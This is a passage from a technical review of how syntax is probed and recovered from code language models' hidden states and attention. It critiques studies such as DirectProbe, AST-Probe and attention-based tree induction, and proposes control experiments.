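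The probe's accuracy is measured on held-out data, but the paper describes no lookup-table baseline, control task or untrained-model baseline. It also describes no description-length measurement or test split with unseen names, and doesn't specify whether the held-out tokens come from different programs.

| Check | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | the token determines the label | position and neighbouring tokens |
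| Control task | the probe memorises tokens | position and the usual shape of programs |
| Untrained model | random mixing is enough | whether the training had to be on code |
| Description length | the probe needs many examples | which cues made the task easy |
| Unseen names | the probe remembers names | shared subwords and naming style |

The paper uses a linear probe so that the result depends on the hidden states and not on the probe's capacity, but linearity only partly ensures this. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear classifier to give arbitrary labels to about 4,000 distinct token vectors. At the input, every occurrence of a subword has the same vector, so the probe can memorize a label for most of the vocabulary in a small dataset.

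Token identity could therefore explain at least the first half of the curve, where accuracy falls. The earliest hidden states are closest to the token's own vector, so labels such as `ForStmt` should be easiest to read there and harder to read as the layers mix in context. Running the control task at each layer would test this. If accuracy on random labels fell and rose in the same way, the curve would show how easy token identity is to read at each layer, and the middle layers might not have lost any syntax.

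Ma and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation. When labels depended on the parent node, accuracy tended to be higher in deeper layers, both in the small models and in CodeLlama and StarCoder. But when the probe had to decide whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree, the best layers were early ones, between 2 and 5. Their probe was more flexible than a linear one, so the studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the layers that appear to encode syntax depend on which syntactic property the probe has to predict.

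### Clusters instead of a classifier

Anand and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of trained probes with DirectProbe, which fits no classifier. It combines the hidden states of two tokens into one point and groups the points into clusters. All points in a cluster must have the same label, and the clusters' convex hulls (the smallest shapes without dents that contain their points) must not overlap. A new point takes the label of a nearby cluster. Anand and colleagues call an encoding linear if every label needs only one cluster, because flat boundaries can then separate the labels.

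The tree-distance test used pairs that begin with a keyword. It had 1,300 pairs for each of the five distances from 2 to 6, so guessing would score 20 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and layer | Second token | Clusters for 5 labels | 2 edges | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, 5 | any | 9 | 87% | 85% | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| CodeBERT, 5 | name | 5 | 86% | 74% | 64% | 68% | 59% |
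| GraphCodeBERT, last | any | 9 | 84% | 78% | 67% | 67% | 57% |
| GraphCodeBERT, last | name | 7 | 79% | 68% | 52% | 57% | 49% |
| CodeGen, last | any | 11 | 61% | 65% | 56% | 54% | 48% |
| CodeGen, last | name | 5 | 68% | 68% | 54% | 55% | 60% |

Accuracy mostly falls as tree distance grows. Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden states lack the information to tell common syntactic structures apart. That conclusion seems too strong, since the scores are two to four times chance. Predicting 5 edges when the true distance is 6 also scores no better than predicting 2. The labels also differ in difficulty, because two tokens 2 edges apart always share a parent, whereas tokens 6 edges apart can be arranged in many ways.

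These accuracies are also consistent with the structural probe's 0.85, because a probe that is off by one edge on many pairs can still rank distances well.

Some errors are unavoidable for CodeGen. In an example from Anand and colleagues, `if` and `var1` are 2 edges apart in `if var1:` but 3 apart in `if var1 == var2:`. CodeGen is a decoder, so its hidden state for a token doesn't depend on later tokens. If the preceding code is the same, the hidden states for `if` and `var1` are identical in both cases, and no method could predict both distances correctly from those two states.

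### Whether linear probes are enough

Anand and colleagues report that all models need significantly more clusters than labels, usually twice as many. They also infer from this that the encoding is non-linear and that researchers can't study it with simple probes. Their tables only partly support this. For pairs of a keyword and a name, 16 of the 32 combinations of model and layer have exactly five clusters for the five distance labels. One of these is layer 5 of CodeBERT, where Wan and colleagues' linear map did best.

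Some of the extra clusters are also tiny. In the data-flow task, the last layers of CodeBERT, CodeT5, PLBART and UniXcoder each have four clusters for three labels, but the fourth contains only one of the 3,600 pairs. If clusters are counted regardless of size, that one pair is enough to suggest a non-linear encoding.

A more basic difficulty lies in how the method combines two tokens. In `if x > 0: return y`, the tokens `if` and `:` are siblings, and so are `return` and `y`. The pairs `if` with `y` and `return` with `:` are not. DirectProbe represents each sibling pair by joining the two hidden states end to end. The point halfway between the two sibling pairs is then

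$$\left(\frac{h_{\text{if}}+h_{\text{return}}}{2},\;\frac{h_{:}+h_{y}}{2}\right)$$

and this is also the point halfway between the two non-sibling pairs. A single cluster of siblings would therefore overlap a single cluster of non-siblings, whatever the model had learned. For tree distance, the method subtracts one hidden state from the other, and the same thing happens: the sibling pairs are 2 edges apart, the others are 4, and their halfway points coincide. Even hidden states that satisfied the structural probe perfectly would need extra clusters.

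Any sample that contains four such pairs will have more clusters than labels. This may well have happened in the samples where the second token could be anything, since every model needed at least three clusters there to separate siblings from non-siblings. It can't have happened in the sibling sample restricted to names, because a middle layer of CodeGen needed only two.

The result does support the narrower conclusion that a linear classifier is a poor tool for relations between two tokens. It adds a score for the first token to a score for the second, so it can't test whether they match. Troshin and Chirkova's results are consistent with this. When they replaced their linear probes with a three-layer network, scores barely changed for tree paths and tree depth. The clear improvement was in predicting data-flow edges, where the input is two tokens' vectors joined end to end. Wan and colleagues'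 probe avoids this weakness because it compares the two vectors by squaring their difference after the linear step.

Karmakar and Robbes argue in *INSPECT* for simple probes because a complex probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of relying on what the model provides. This is a risk for code because hidden states contain enough information about neighbouring tokens for a flexible probe to work out some syntax on its own. But a simple linear probe can miss information that is encoded non-linearly. Either effect could explain why a non-linear probe scores higher than a linear one, and the control task can help to separate them. If the non-linear probe gains ten points over the linear one on real labels and none on random labels, memorisation is unlikely to explain the gain.

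DirectProbe needs the same check. It has no trained weights, but it stores training examples in clusters and labels a new pair according to nearby examples. Two pairs that each consist of `if` and a colon will usually be close together, whether or not the model represents the relation between the two tokens. Anand and colleagues could measure this effect by assigning a random label to each combination of token texts and running the clustering again.

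## Rebuilding the whole tree from a model

Probes for tree distance and node types make each prediction separately, so the predictions may not fit together into one tree. A stricter test is to rebuild the complete syntax tree from the model and compare it with the parser's. Wan and colleagues did this for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT without training a probe, while Hernández López and colleagues trained one. Both methods begin by estimating one number for each pair of neighbouring tokens.

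### From gaps to a tree

That number is the syntactic distance, which Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Straight to the Tree*, used to parse English and Chinese. (This is not the group behind CodeSyntax.) It is the height of the lowest node that covers both neighbours, in a version of the tree where every inner node has exactly two children. To get this version, one merges single-child nodes into their children. A node with more than two children keeps its leftmost child, and an extra, unlabelled node takes the rest. For `if x > 0: y = x` the distances are:

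| Gap between | `if`, `x` | `x`, `>` | `>`, `0` | `0`, `:` | `:`, `y` | `y`, `=` | `=`, `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A greedy algorithm turns these numbers back into a tree. It cuts the snippet at the largest gap, then does the same to each part until only single tokens remain. The first cut separates `if` from the other seven tokens. The largest gap among those seven is 4, so the second cut separates `x > 0` from `: y = x`. The algorithm then separates `x` from `> 0`, the colon from `y = x`, and so on. Removing the extra nodes then restores the parser's tree.

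The tree depends only on how the gaps rank, so a model can get every distance wrong and still produce the right tree. But one badly ranked gap can cause an error that later cuts can't fix. If the gap between `y` and `=` measured 6, the first cut would split the assignment `y = x`.

An earlier version of the algorithm scored words instead of gaps. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) showed in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* that this version can't produce some trees and favours right-branching ones, in which each cut removes a single word from the left. English trees also tend to branch to the right, so this bias inflated the scores. One language model's score fell from 47.0 to 33.8 with the algorithm's mirror image.

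Cutting at gaps avoids the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the gap-based algorithm on random numbers. It scored 18.30 on English sentences and 18.27 on the same sentences with the words in reverse order, so the algorithm itself doesn't favor left or right branching.

### What constituent F1 rewards

Researchers usually score a rebuilt tree by comparing its constituents with those of the true tree. Ignoring labels, the snippet's true tree has three constituents: the whole statement, `x > 0` and `y = x`. A binary tree over eight tokens always has seven. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of constituents in both trees.

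| Tree for the snippet | True constituents found | F1 | F1 without the whole snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Random cuts, on average | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Right-branching | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Binary tree with every true constituent | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Every tree contains the whole snippet, so that match is free. The right-branching tree also finds `y = x`, simply because the assignment comes last. Even a binary tree that contains every true constituent gets only 0.60, since its four extra constituents count as errors. For a program with $n$ tokens and $T$ distinct constituents, the highest score a binary tree can reach is

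$$F_1^{\max} = \frac{2T}{n-1+T}$$

*Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (Kim, Dyer and Rush, 2019) puts this ceiling at 0.843 for English and 0.811 for Chinese on standard test sets. Syntax trees for code can be much flatter, which lowers the ceiling. The call `f(a, b, c)` has eight tokens but only two constituents, the call and its argument list, so the ceiling is 0.44. A right-branching tree reaches it because it contains both constituents. For a list of 20 names between square brackets, the ceiling is 0.05.

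Papers differ in whether they drop the whole-sentence constituent, whether they average F1 over sentences or compute it once over all the pooled constituents, and how they treat punctuation. Kim, Dyer and Rush discard punctuation, which they note is usually a strong signal of where constituents start and end.

In code, punctuation is part of the program, so a simple rule can use it to find constituents. One such rule cuts first after a colon, then before the colon, then after `if`, and otherwise from left to right. On the snippet, it finds all three true constituents and reaches the ceiling of 0.60 using only two symbols. A model's score should therefore be compared with a rule like this as well as with right-branching trees.

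### Trees from attention without training

Wan and colleagues adapted their method from Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, a study of English. They assume that two neighbouring tokens belong together if the model treats them alike. For hidden states, the size of the gap is the ordinary distance between the two vectors. For attention, it measures how differently the two tokens distribute their attention. One such measure is the Hellinger distance between the weights $p$ and $q$ leaving the two tokens:

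$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

The distance between two tokens' attention patterns is 0 if the tokens attend to the same places in the same proportions, and 1 if they attend to entirely different places. The greedy algorithm then cuts where the attention pattern changes most. The table gives the F1 scores for Python on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of the tree | F1 | F1 with right-branching bias |
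|---|---|---|
| Random cuts | 16.93 | |
| Balanced tree | 16.79 | |
| Left-branching tree | 18.49 | |
| Right-branching tree | 26.36 | |
| CodeBERT, input vectors | 19.13 | |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 | 50.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 | 54.80 |

Both models beat the right-branching tree, by 19 and 25 points. English models did much worse by this comparison. In Kim, Choi and colleagues' main test, the right-branching tree scored 39.4, and only one of their eight models beat it, by 0.7 points. One possible reason is that their English text had no punctuation, whereas code keeps its brackets, commas and colons. If a head's attention pattern changes sharply at each delimiter, the algorithm will split the code there and can produce a fairly good tree even if the head has no information about nesting. The low score of the input vectors doesn't rule this out, because there is no reason for a colon's input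 vector to be especially far from those of its neighbours.

Some uninformative heads would also produce the right-branching tree. If a head spreads its attention evenly, every gap is 0, and if it always attends to the next token, nearly every gap is 1. Either way the gaps are tied, and an implementation that breaks ties by choosing the leftmost gap will cut off one token at a time from the left. Such heads should be compared with the right-branching tree's score of 26.36, not the 16.93 of random cuts.

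#### How much selection there was

Each model's score is the best across all layers, heads and distance functions. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the average of a layer's heads serves as a thirteenth attention map. Two distance functions are applied to each attention map and two to each layer's hidden states, which gives 336 candidates per model. CodeBERT's best tree came from the averaged attention in layer 8, and GraphCodeBERT's came from head 10 in the same layer.

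Luck and fixed positional patterns can both raise the result, as they can whenever a best head is chosen. Kim, Choi and colleagues made their choices on separate validation sentences, but Wan and colleagues don't mention doing so, and they don't include a randomly initialised model for comparison. In the English study, random networks scored about 20, against 18.1 for random trees, but those figures are averages, so they don't show what the best of hundreds of random candidates would score.

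Selection also weakens the claim that the method works without training, because finding the best candidate requires correct trees. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, examined English parsers whose developers had tuned them on 1,700 annotated sentences. An ordinary supervised parser beat them all after training on 50 of those sentences, with 5 more for tuning. The same comparison would be easy to run for code, since code parsers produce annotated trees automatically. It would show how close to 51.34 a small parser could get when trained on no more trees than the selection required.

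Wan and colleagues conclude that attention is a better source of trees than hidden states. The English study found the same for most of its models, so they may be right. But 312 of the 336 candidates come from attention and only 24 from hidden states, so attention has many more chances to produce a high score.

#### The right-branching bias

Wan and colleagues also tried enlarging the gaps on the left, which pushes the tree towards right-branching. Kim, Choi and colleagues' version of this adjustment is

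$$\hat d_i = d_i + \lambda\,\bar d\left(1-\frac{i-1}{m-1}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of gaps and $\bar d$ their average. With $\lambda = 1$, the first gap grows by the average gap and the last one doesn't change. Wan and colleagues print a different formula, with $i-1$ in the denominator. It would divide by zero at the first gap and favour cuts on the right after that. Since their scores rose, their code presumably uses the original version.

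Adding the bias raised CodeBERT's score by 4.8 points and GraphCodeBERT's by 3.5. Wan and colleagues infer that the models don't fully capture how syntax trees lean to the right. However, the best candidate also changed. With the bias, the averaged attention in layer 9 scored highest for both models, so the increases don't show how the bias affects any single head.

Scores for individual constructs also moved in different directions. GraphCodeBERT found 96 per cent of parameter lists without the bias and 75 per cent with it. CodeBERT found 70 per cent of assignments without the bias and 56 per cent with it, which Wan and colleagues attribute to assignments not leaning to the right. But GraphCodeBERT found slightly more assignments with the bias, so the change of candidate is at least as likely an explanation.

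#### Scoring with a randomly chosen leaf

Wan and colleagues compared pairs of leaves instead of constituents. They took one pair for each inner node, choosing a leaf at random wherever a branch had several.

Reducing each node to a pair of leaves can penalise a correct tree. In the binary tree for the snippet, the root joins `if` to a part with seven tokens. If leaves are drawn independently for each tree, two identical trees will agree on the root only one time in seven. The method can also reward a wrong tree. If the true assignment node becomes the pair `y` and `=`, a tree that wrongly groups `y =` will match it.

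Hernández López and colleagues criticise the measure both for the random choice and for comparing trees of different kinds, since the parser's tree has labels and nodes with many children while the induced tree has neither. Both objections seem right. The random choice is unlikely to explain the 25-point lead over right-branching trees, because the baselines went through the same procedure. But because of the random choice, 51.34 isn't the percentage of correct constituents, and readers can't compare it with F1 scores from other papers.

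### AST-Probe

Hernández López and colleagues wanted to recover the complete tree, including labels. They adapted Shen, Lin and colleagues' encoding, which stores a tree as three vectors:

- $\mathbf{d}$ holds the syntactic distances between neighbouring tokens.
- $\mathbf{c}$ holds the label of the lowest node that covers each pair of neighbours.
- $\mathbf{u}$ holds the label of any single-child node directly above a token.

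For the snippet, $\mathbf{d}$ is (5, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1). The vector $\mathbf{c}$ has `if_statement` first, `comparison_operator` second, and the merged label `block`–`expression_statement`–`assignment` sixth. Its other four entries are ∅, which marks the extra nodes. All eight entries of $\mathbf{u}$ are also ∅, though a `break` in a longer program would get `break_statement` there. Since ∅ shows which nodes to remove, a perfect prediction restores the original tree and scores 1, so the ceiling on binary trees does not apply.

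The probe first projects each hidden state onto a smaller space with a matrix $B$. The squared distance between two projected neighbours gives the size of the gap:

$$\hat d_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i\rVert^2$$

The probe chooses a label for $\mathbf{c}$ by comparing the difference between the two projected vectors with each label's learned vector and taking the best match. For $\mathbf{u}$, it does the same with the projected vector of a single token.

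Training pushes the rows of $B$ to have length 1 and to lie at right angles to one another. $B$ can then select directions in the hidden space but can't stretch or shrink them, unlike the matrix in the structural probe. For the gaps, training uses a ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\; 1-\operatorname{sign}(d_i-d_j)(\hat d_i-\hat d_j)\big)$$

The first two gaps in the snippet have true sizes 5 and 2. This pair adds nothing to the loss as long as the first prediction exceeds the second by at least 1, whatever the two predicted values are.

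In the main experiments, the probes projected onto 128 dimensions, so $B$ had 98,304 entries, a sixth as many as a full-width structural probe. Each probe was trained on 20,000 functions in one language and tested on another 4,000. The table gives labelled constituent F1 for each model's best layer.

| Hidden states | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, input embeddings | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
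| CodeBERT, random layers | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| RoBERTa | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |

GraphCodeBERT scores higher than CodeBERT in all three languages, but by so little that Hernández López and colleagues decline to say which is better. They don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

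#### What RoBERTa's score implies

RoBERTa was trained on natural-language text, yet it scores higher than CodeBERTa in Python and JavaScript. CodeBERTa has only half as many layers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. In each of the three languages, RoBERTa's improvement over the random layers is between 82 and 86 per cent of CodeBERT's.

A plausible explanation for RoBERTa's high score is that training on any text teaches a model to record which tokens are nearby and in what order, and perhaps which bracket closes which. The probe then learns from 20,000 parsed functions how those cues relate to Python's constructs. If so, much of the grammar is in the probe, and the hidden states supply the context it needs. RoBERTa probably did not learn Python's grammar from English, and the code in Wikipedia, which is part of its training text, seems too little to explain the score.

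Training on code then adds the remaining 0.07 in Python, 0.06 in JavaScript and 0.05 in Go, a small gain in each language.

#### What the random-layer floor leaves open

Hernández López and colleagues take the gap between the trained models and the two baselines as proof that the probe is valid. The baselines show that the probe can't build good trees from the tokens' identities alone, or from identities that random layers have mixed. Some of the baselines' score comes from the outermost constituent, which always has the same label and covers all the tokens because every snippet is a function.

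But random layers barely improve on the input embeddings in Python and Go, and do slightly worse in JavaScript. They evidently give the probe almost no usable context, so they are a weak stand-in for a model that encodes a token's neighbours but nothing about nesting.

The floor may even be lower than the score a simple lexical rule would get. In both `x > 0` and `0 > x`, the gap before `>` has to be larger than the gap after it. Squared distance ignores order, so if the vectors depend only on the tokens, `x` and `0` are each as far from `>` in one expression as in the other. The probe then can't rank the gaps correctly in both expressions, although the rule "cut before an operator first" gets both right.

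A stronger baseline would give the same probe each token's input embedding together with those of the two tokens on either side. If this scored 0.65, local context would be enough to explain most of RoBERTa's result. If it stayed near 0.40, the trained layers would have to be adding something more, such as bracket matching over longer stretches. A control task with shuffled labels would separately test whether the probe memorises which label goes with which tokens.

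Part of a trained probe's score can come from the probe's own training. In the English study, Kim, Choi and colleagues trained a linear probe on annotated trees to predict gaps from the hidden states of XLNet, a language model. When XLNet's weights were random, the probe scored 41.2, slightly more than the 40.1 their training-free method got from the fully trained model. With trained weights, the probe scored from 58.0 to 65.1, depending on the XLNet layer. AST-Probe's 0.755 and Wan and colleagues' 51.34 for GraphCodeBERT therefore differ in more than the scoring rule, because only AST-Probe's score includes what a probe learned from thousands of trees.

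### Whether syntax occupies 64 to 128 dimensions

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the projection from 8 to 512 dimensions, doubling it each time. F1 peaked at 64 or 128 dimensions and then fell. They conclude that the models store syntax compactly, in 8 to 17 per cent of their 768 dimensions.

The rise is good evidence that a small projection is enough for this probe. The fall is weaker evidence about the model, because it follows from the way the probe works. Hernández López and colleagues explain that projecting onto all 768 dimensions under the right-angle constraint only rotates the hidden states. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the probe has to use the raw distance between the vectors, including all the differences unrelated to syntax. A matrix without the constraint could shrink the unhelpful directions to zero, so its score wouldn't need to fall for this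 reason.

The peak is therefore the size at which this probe best balances useful directions against distracting ones. It could shift with a different loss, more training programs or another set of labels. Its position is also uncertain because the experiment tested no sizes between 64 and 128 or between 128 and 256.

The result also doesn't show that the other 640 dimensions lack syntax. The same information could be present in several places, and the probe could be using only the one that is easiest to use. One could check this by removing the 128 dimensions that the first probe found and training a second probe on the rest. If the second probe also scored around 0.7, the claim that syntax occupies only a small part of the space would be wrong, though a small part would still be enough to recover the syntax.

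Hernández López and colleagues use their finding to explain why hidden states did worse than attention in Wan and colleagues' experiment, which measured distances in the full space. Their explanation is plausible because, at full width, the distance part of AST-Probe ranks gaps in the same order as one of Wan and colleagues' distance functions. The much larger number of attention candidates could also explain the result.

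### Larger models and decoders

No one seems to have published a whole-tree reconstruction for a large, recent code model. *CoHalLo* reuses the three-vector encoding, but with CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. It fine-tunes a model to recognise faulty generated code, then rebuilds a tree from the hidden states and ranks the program's lines by comparing that tree with the parser's. The top-ranked line was faulty in 43 per cent of cases, and at least one of the top five was faulty in 74 per cent.

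These results show that the comparison helps find faults, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about syntax. The paper treats the structures that remain in the rebuilt tree as the ones that matter for detecting faults, but it also treats differences from the parser's tree as signs of a fault. Some of those differences will be probe errors, since even AST-Probe misses about a quarter of the constituents in normal Python code.

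Work on newer models has tested smaller pieces of the tree. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* predicts node types in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* tests pairs of tokens, and avoids trained probes because of their known problems. It compares CodeSSM, which uses long convolutions in place of attention, with a transformer of similar size trained on the same amount of data. Before fine-tuning, CodeSSM's hidden states gave better results on syntax than the transformer's. After fine-tuning to infer variable types, CodeSSM lost syntactic information, especially about tokens close together in the tree, while the transformer gained some. Hernández López and colleagues had planned to look for this kind of loss by comparing the low-dimensional spaces that their probe finds before and after fine-tuning.

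Applying either method to decoders would require some changes. For the method without training, the difficulty is the restriction to earlier tokens. If a decoder head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the Hellinger distance across the gap after token $i$ is

$$H_i = \sqrt{1-\sqrt{\frac{i}{i+1}}}$$

which is 0.54 for the first gap, 0.43 for the second and 0.25 for the seventh. The gaps shrink steadily from left to right, so the algorithm builds a right-branching tree and scores 0.40 on the snippet, although the head ignores the code entirely.

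Li, Liu and colleagues found this bias with random weights. Attention restricted to earlier words scored 20.44 on English and 13.17 on reversed English, while unrestricted attention scored about 18.3 on both. When they trained GPT-2 on each version, it scored lower on English (31.09) than on reversed English (36.29), so a trained head can outweigh the bias. An analyst would still need a baseline with random attention under the same restriction. Random hidden states didn't show the bias.

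AST-Probe has a different problem, because some labels depend on code that comes later. In Python, `[x, y]` is a `list` and `[x for x in y]` is a `list_comprehension`. The encoding puts that label on the gap between `[` and `x`, where a decoder's hidden states are identical in both cases, so no probe could predict both labels correctly. Splitting off the rightmost child instead of the leftmost would move the label to the gap before the closing bracket, when the decoder has processed the whole expression.

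## Whether the model uses the signal that aligns

Neither probes nor attention scores show whether a model uses the syntactic information they find. An attention head can put its largest weights on sibling tokens and still pass on almost nothing from them. One check is to measure what the head passes on. Another is to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

### Large weights and small contributions

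A head transforms each hidden state before passing it on. Its output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h) = (hW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state entering the layer at position $j$. The matrix $W^V$ and the offset $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's share of the projection back to full width. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(h_j)$ instead of the weight alone.

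Suppose that when processing `=`, a head gives `y` a weight of 0.36 and the colon a weight of 0.05. If the transformed vector for `y` has length 0.5 and the one for the colon has length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.18 and 0.25, so the colon contributes more with about a seventh of the weight. Most differences in vector length are much smaller than this tenfold one, but in BERT's most variable head the longest transformed vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

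Vector lengths also help explain why the separator marker in BERT has little effect despite its large attention weights. Its transformed vector tends to be short where its weight is large (rank correlation −0.69). Commas and full stops show the same pattern more weakly. This matters for code because punctuation accounts for many of the sibling pairs.

Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated the analysis on CodeBERT with 5,000 snippets each of Java and Python. In both languages, the markers at the start and end of the input had high average weights but contributed less than names. For Python, they also scored agreement with syntax using Wan and colleagues' measure, the share of token pairs scoring above 0.3 that have the same parent. They applied it once to the weights and once to the lengths of the weighted vectors, rescaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the best agreement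 in each of several layers.

| Layer | Weights alone | Weight times vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

The paper gives two contradictory pairs of figures for layer 10, one favouring the product and the other favouring the weights. Saad and Sharma conclude that the product generally captures syntax better than the weights do.

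A cut-off of 0.3 means different things on the two scales, which makes the comparison less direct. The attention weights leaving a token sum to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3. On the rescaled lengths, one very long vector can leave nearly every other pair below the cut-off, while a map with similar lengths throughout can have hundreds of pairs above it. Keeping the same number of pairs from each map would be fairer.

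The markers could also explain part of the gap. Wan and colleagues excluded the separator from their counts, but Saad and Sharma don't say whether they did. If the markers stayed in, every large weight on a marker counted as a miss, and multiplying by a short vector would have removed many of those misses. The start marker drew the most attention in layers 2 through 4, which fits the large gaps in layers 2 and 4 but not the result for layer 3.

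Neither version of the score has a positional baseline. Multiplying by vector lengths doesn't replace one, because a next-token head still points to the next token after the multiplication. Lengths also leave out direction, so the score can count two long vectors as large contributions even when they point in opposite directions and cancel in the head's sum. And later layers may not use the head's output.

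### The dispute over attention as explanation

Natural language researchers had already argued about whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if it does, attention weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions. They mainly studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

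Jain and Wallace found neither property consistently. For the BiLSTM on text classification, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) was between 0.08 and 0.47. In a simpler model whose vectors each represented a single word, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. They suggest that the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from many words, so a weight on one position isn't a weight on one word. They also searched for alternative weights that left the prediction unchanged, and in one negative film review they could move the attention from "waste" to "was".

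Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models that made the same predictions with different attention, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

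They then gave the weights to a simple model that processed each word in isolation. On three of four datasets, the original weights helped it far more than the alternative ones. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, for example, the F1 score was 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the alternative ones. The trained attention therefore contained useful information, even though a model could make the same predictions with a different pattern.

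Neither paper tested transformers or code, but one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks would be easy to adapt. They fixed the attention to be even across all words and retrained the model. On one news dataset, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned attention weights added little there. An analyst could likewise make a well-aligned head in a code model attend evenly. If no prediction changed, those predictions would not depend on the head's agreement with the tree, at least while the other heads were working.

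### Causal tests and their controls

To test use directly, an experimenter needs a prediction that depends on the tree. Python offers a convenient one:

```
if x > 0:              if x > 0:
    y = x                  y = x
    z = y              z = y
```

An `else` at the left margin can follow the program on the left, but it would be a syntax error after the one on the right. The programs differ by four spaces, and the tree distance between the `y` on the second line and `z` rises from 6 to 8. A model that uses the tree should give `else` a higher probability after the left program than after the right one.

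| Intervention | Expected result if the model uses the signal | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the best-aligned heads | the difference in the probability of `else` shrinks | equally many other heads from the same layers |
| Patch a head's output from the left program into the right one | `else` becomes more likely | patches from a program with the same tree, and patches of other heads |
| Erase the subspace that a probe found | the difference shrinks | random directions that remove as much of the hidden states |
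| Edit the code so that its tree changes | the signal and the prediction both follow the new tree | edits of similar size that leave the tree unchanged |

#### Removing heads

Removing a head means replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Averages are usually safer, because zeros can give later layers input unlike anything they received in training. Removing any large set of heads will damage a model, so the test needs a control. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removes the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the sets of interest, and repeats the draw five times.

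*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a control that swaps each chosen head for the head in the same layer with the lowest causal score. Removing the chosen heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas the control reached zero only after almost every head was removed. However, the control heads were selected for having little effect, so the test is easy to pass. Random heads from the same layers, with output vectors of similar length, would be a stricter comparison.

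A clear effect from zeroing a head doesn't prove that the head uses structure. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) zeroed heads in GPT-2 while the model chose between singular and plural verbs. One head in the lowest layer always had a strong effect. The paper suggests that, because this head was so early in the network, it used information about particular words, perhaps ones that often occur together, rather than sentence structure.

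*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 180 transformers with two or three layers, some of which had heads that tracked nested structure. Disabling one type of head made the models' behaviour less hierarchical, as expected, but disabling another type made it more hierarchical. A head that aligns well with the tree could therefore push the output away from what the tree requires.

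If removing a head has no effect, other heads may be doing the same job. Removing progressively larger sets would help to test this.

#### Patching, erasing and editing

Patching copies part of the model's computation from one program into another. If a head's output from the left program makes `else` more likely after the right program, the head carries information that the prediction depends on. The control uses a copy of the left program indented by eight spaces instead of four. It patches the head's output from this copy into the original left program. Both versions have the same tree, so the probability of `else` should barely change.

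To erase a subspace, the experimenter subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies in it. AST-Probe's matrix $B$ has rows of length 1 at right angles to one another, so the remaining vector is

$$h' = h - B^{\top}B\,h$$

Removing a random 128-dimensional subspace from CodeBERT's 768-dimensional hidden states removes a sixth of their squared length on average. The probe's subspace might contain half of the squared length, and removing it would then harm the model's predictions more, whatever those dimensions encode. The random control therefore has to remove the same amount of squared length as well as the same number of dimensions. If a new probe can still rebuild the trees from the remaining vectors, unchanged predictions would not show that the model doesn't use syntax.

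An edit changes the code but not the model, so it tests only whether the signal and the prediction both follow the tree. They could do so for separate reasons, or because both depend on a simpler cue. In the example, a rule that allowed `else` after any indented line would give the right answer both times. Replacing `if x > 0:` with `with x:` would expose such a rule, because a `with` block has the same indentation but can't take an `else`. If the prediction is still correct after that change, patching can show whether it depends on the aligned signal.

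### Predicting whether generated code is correct

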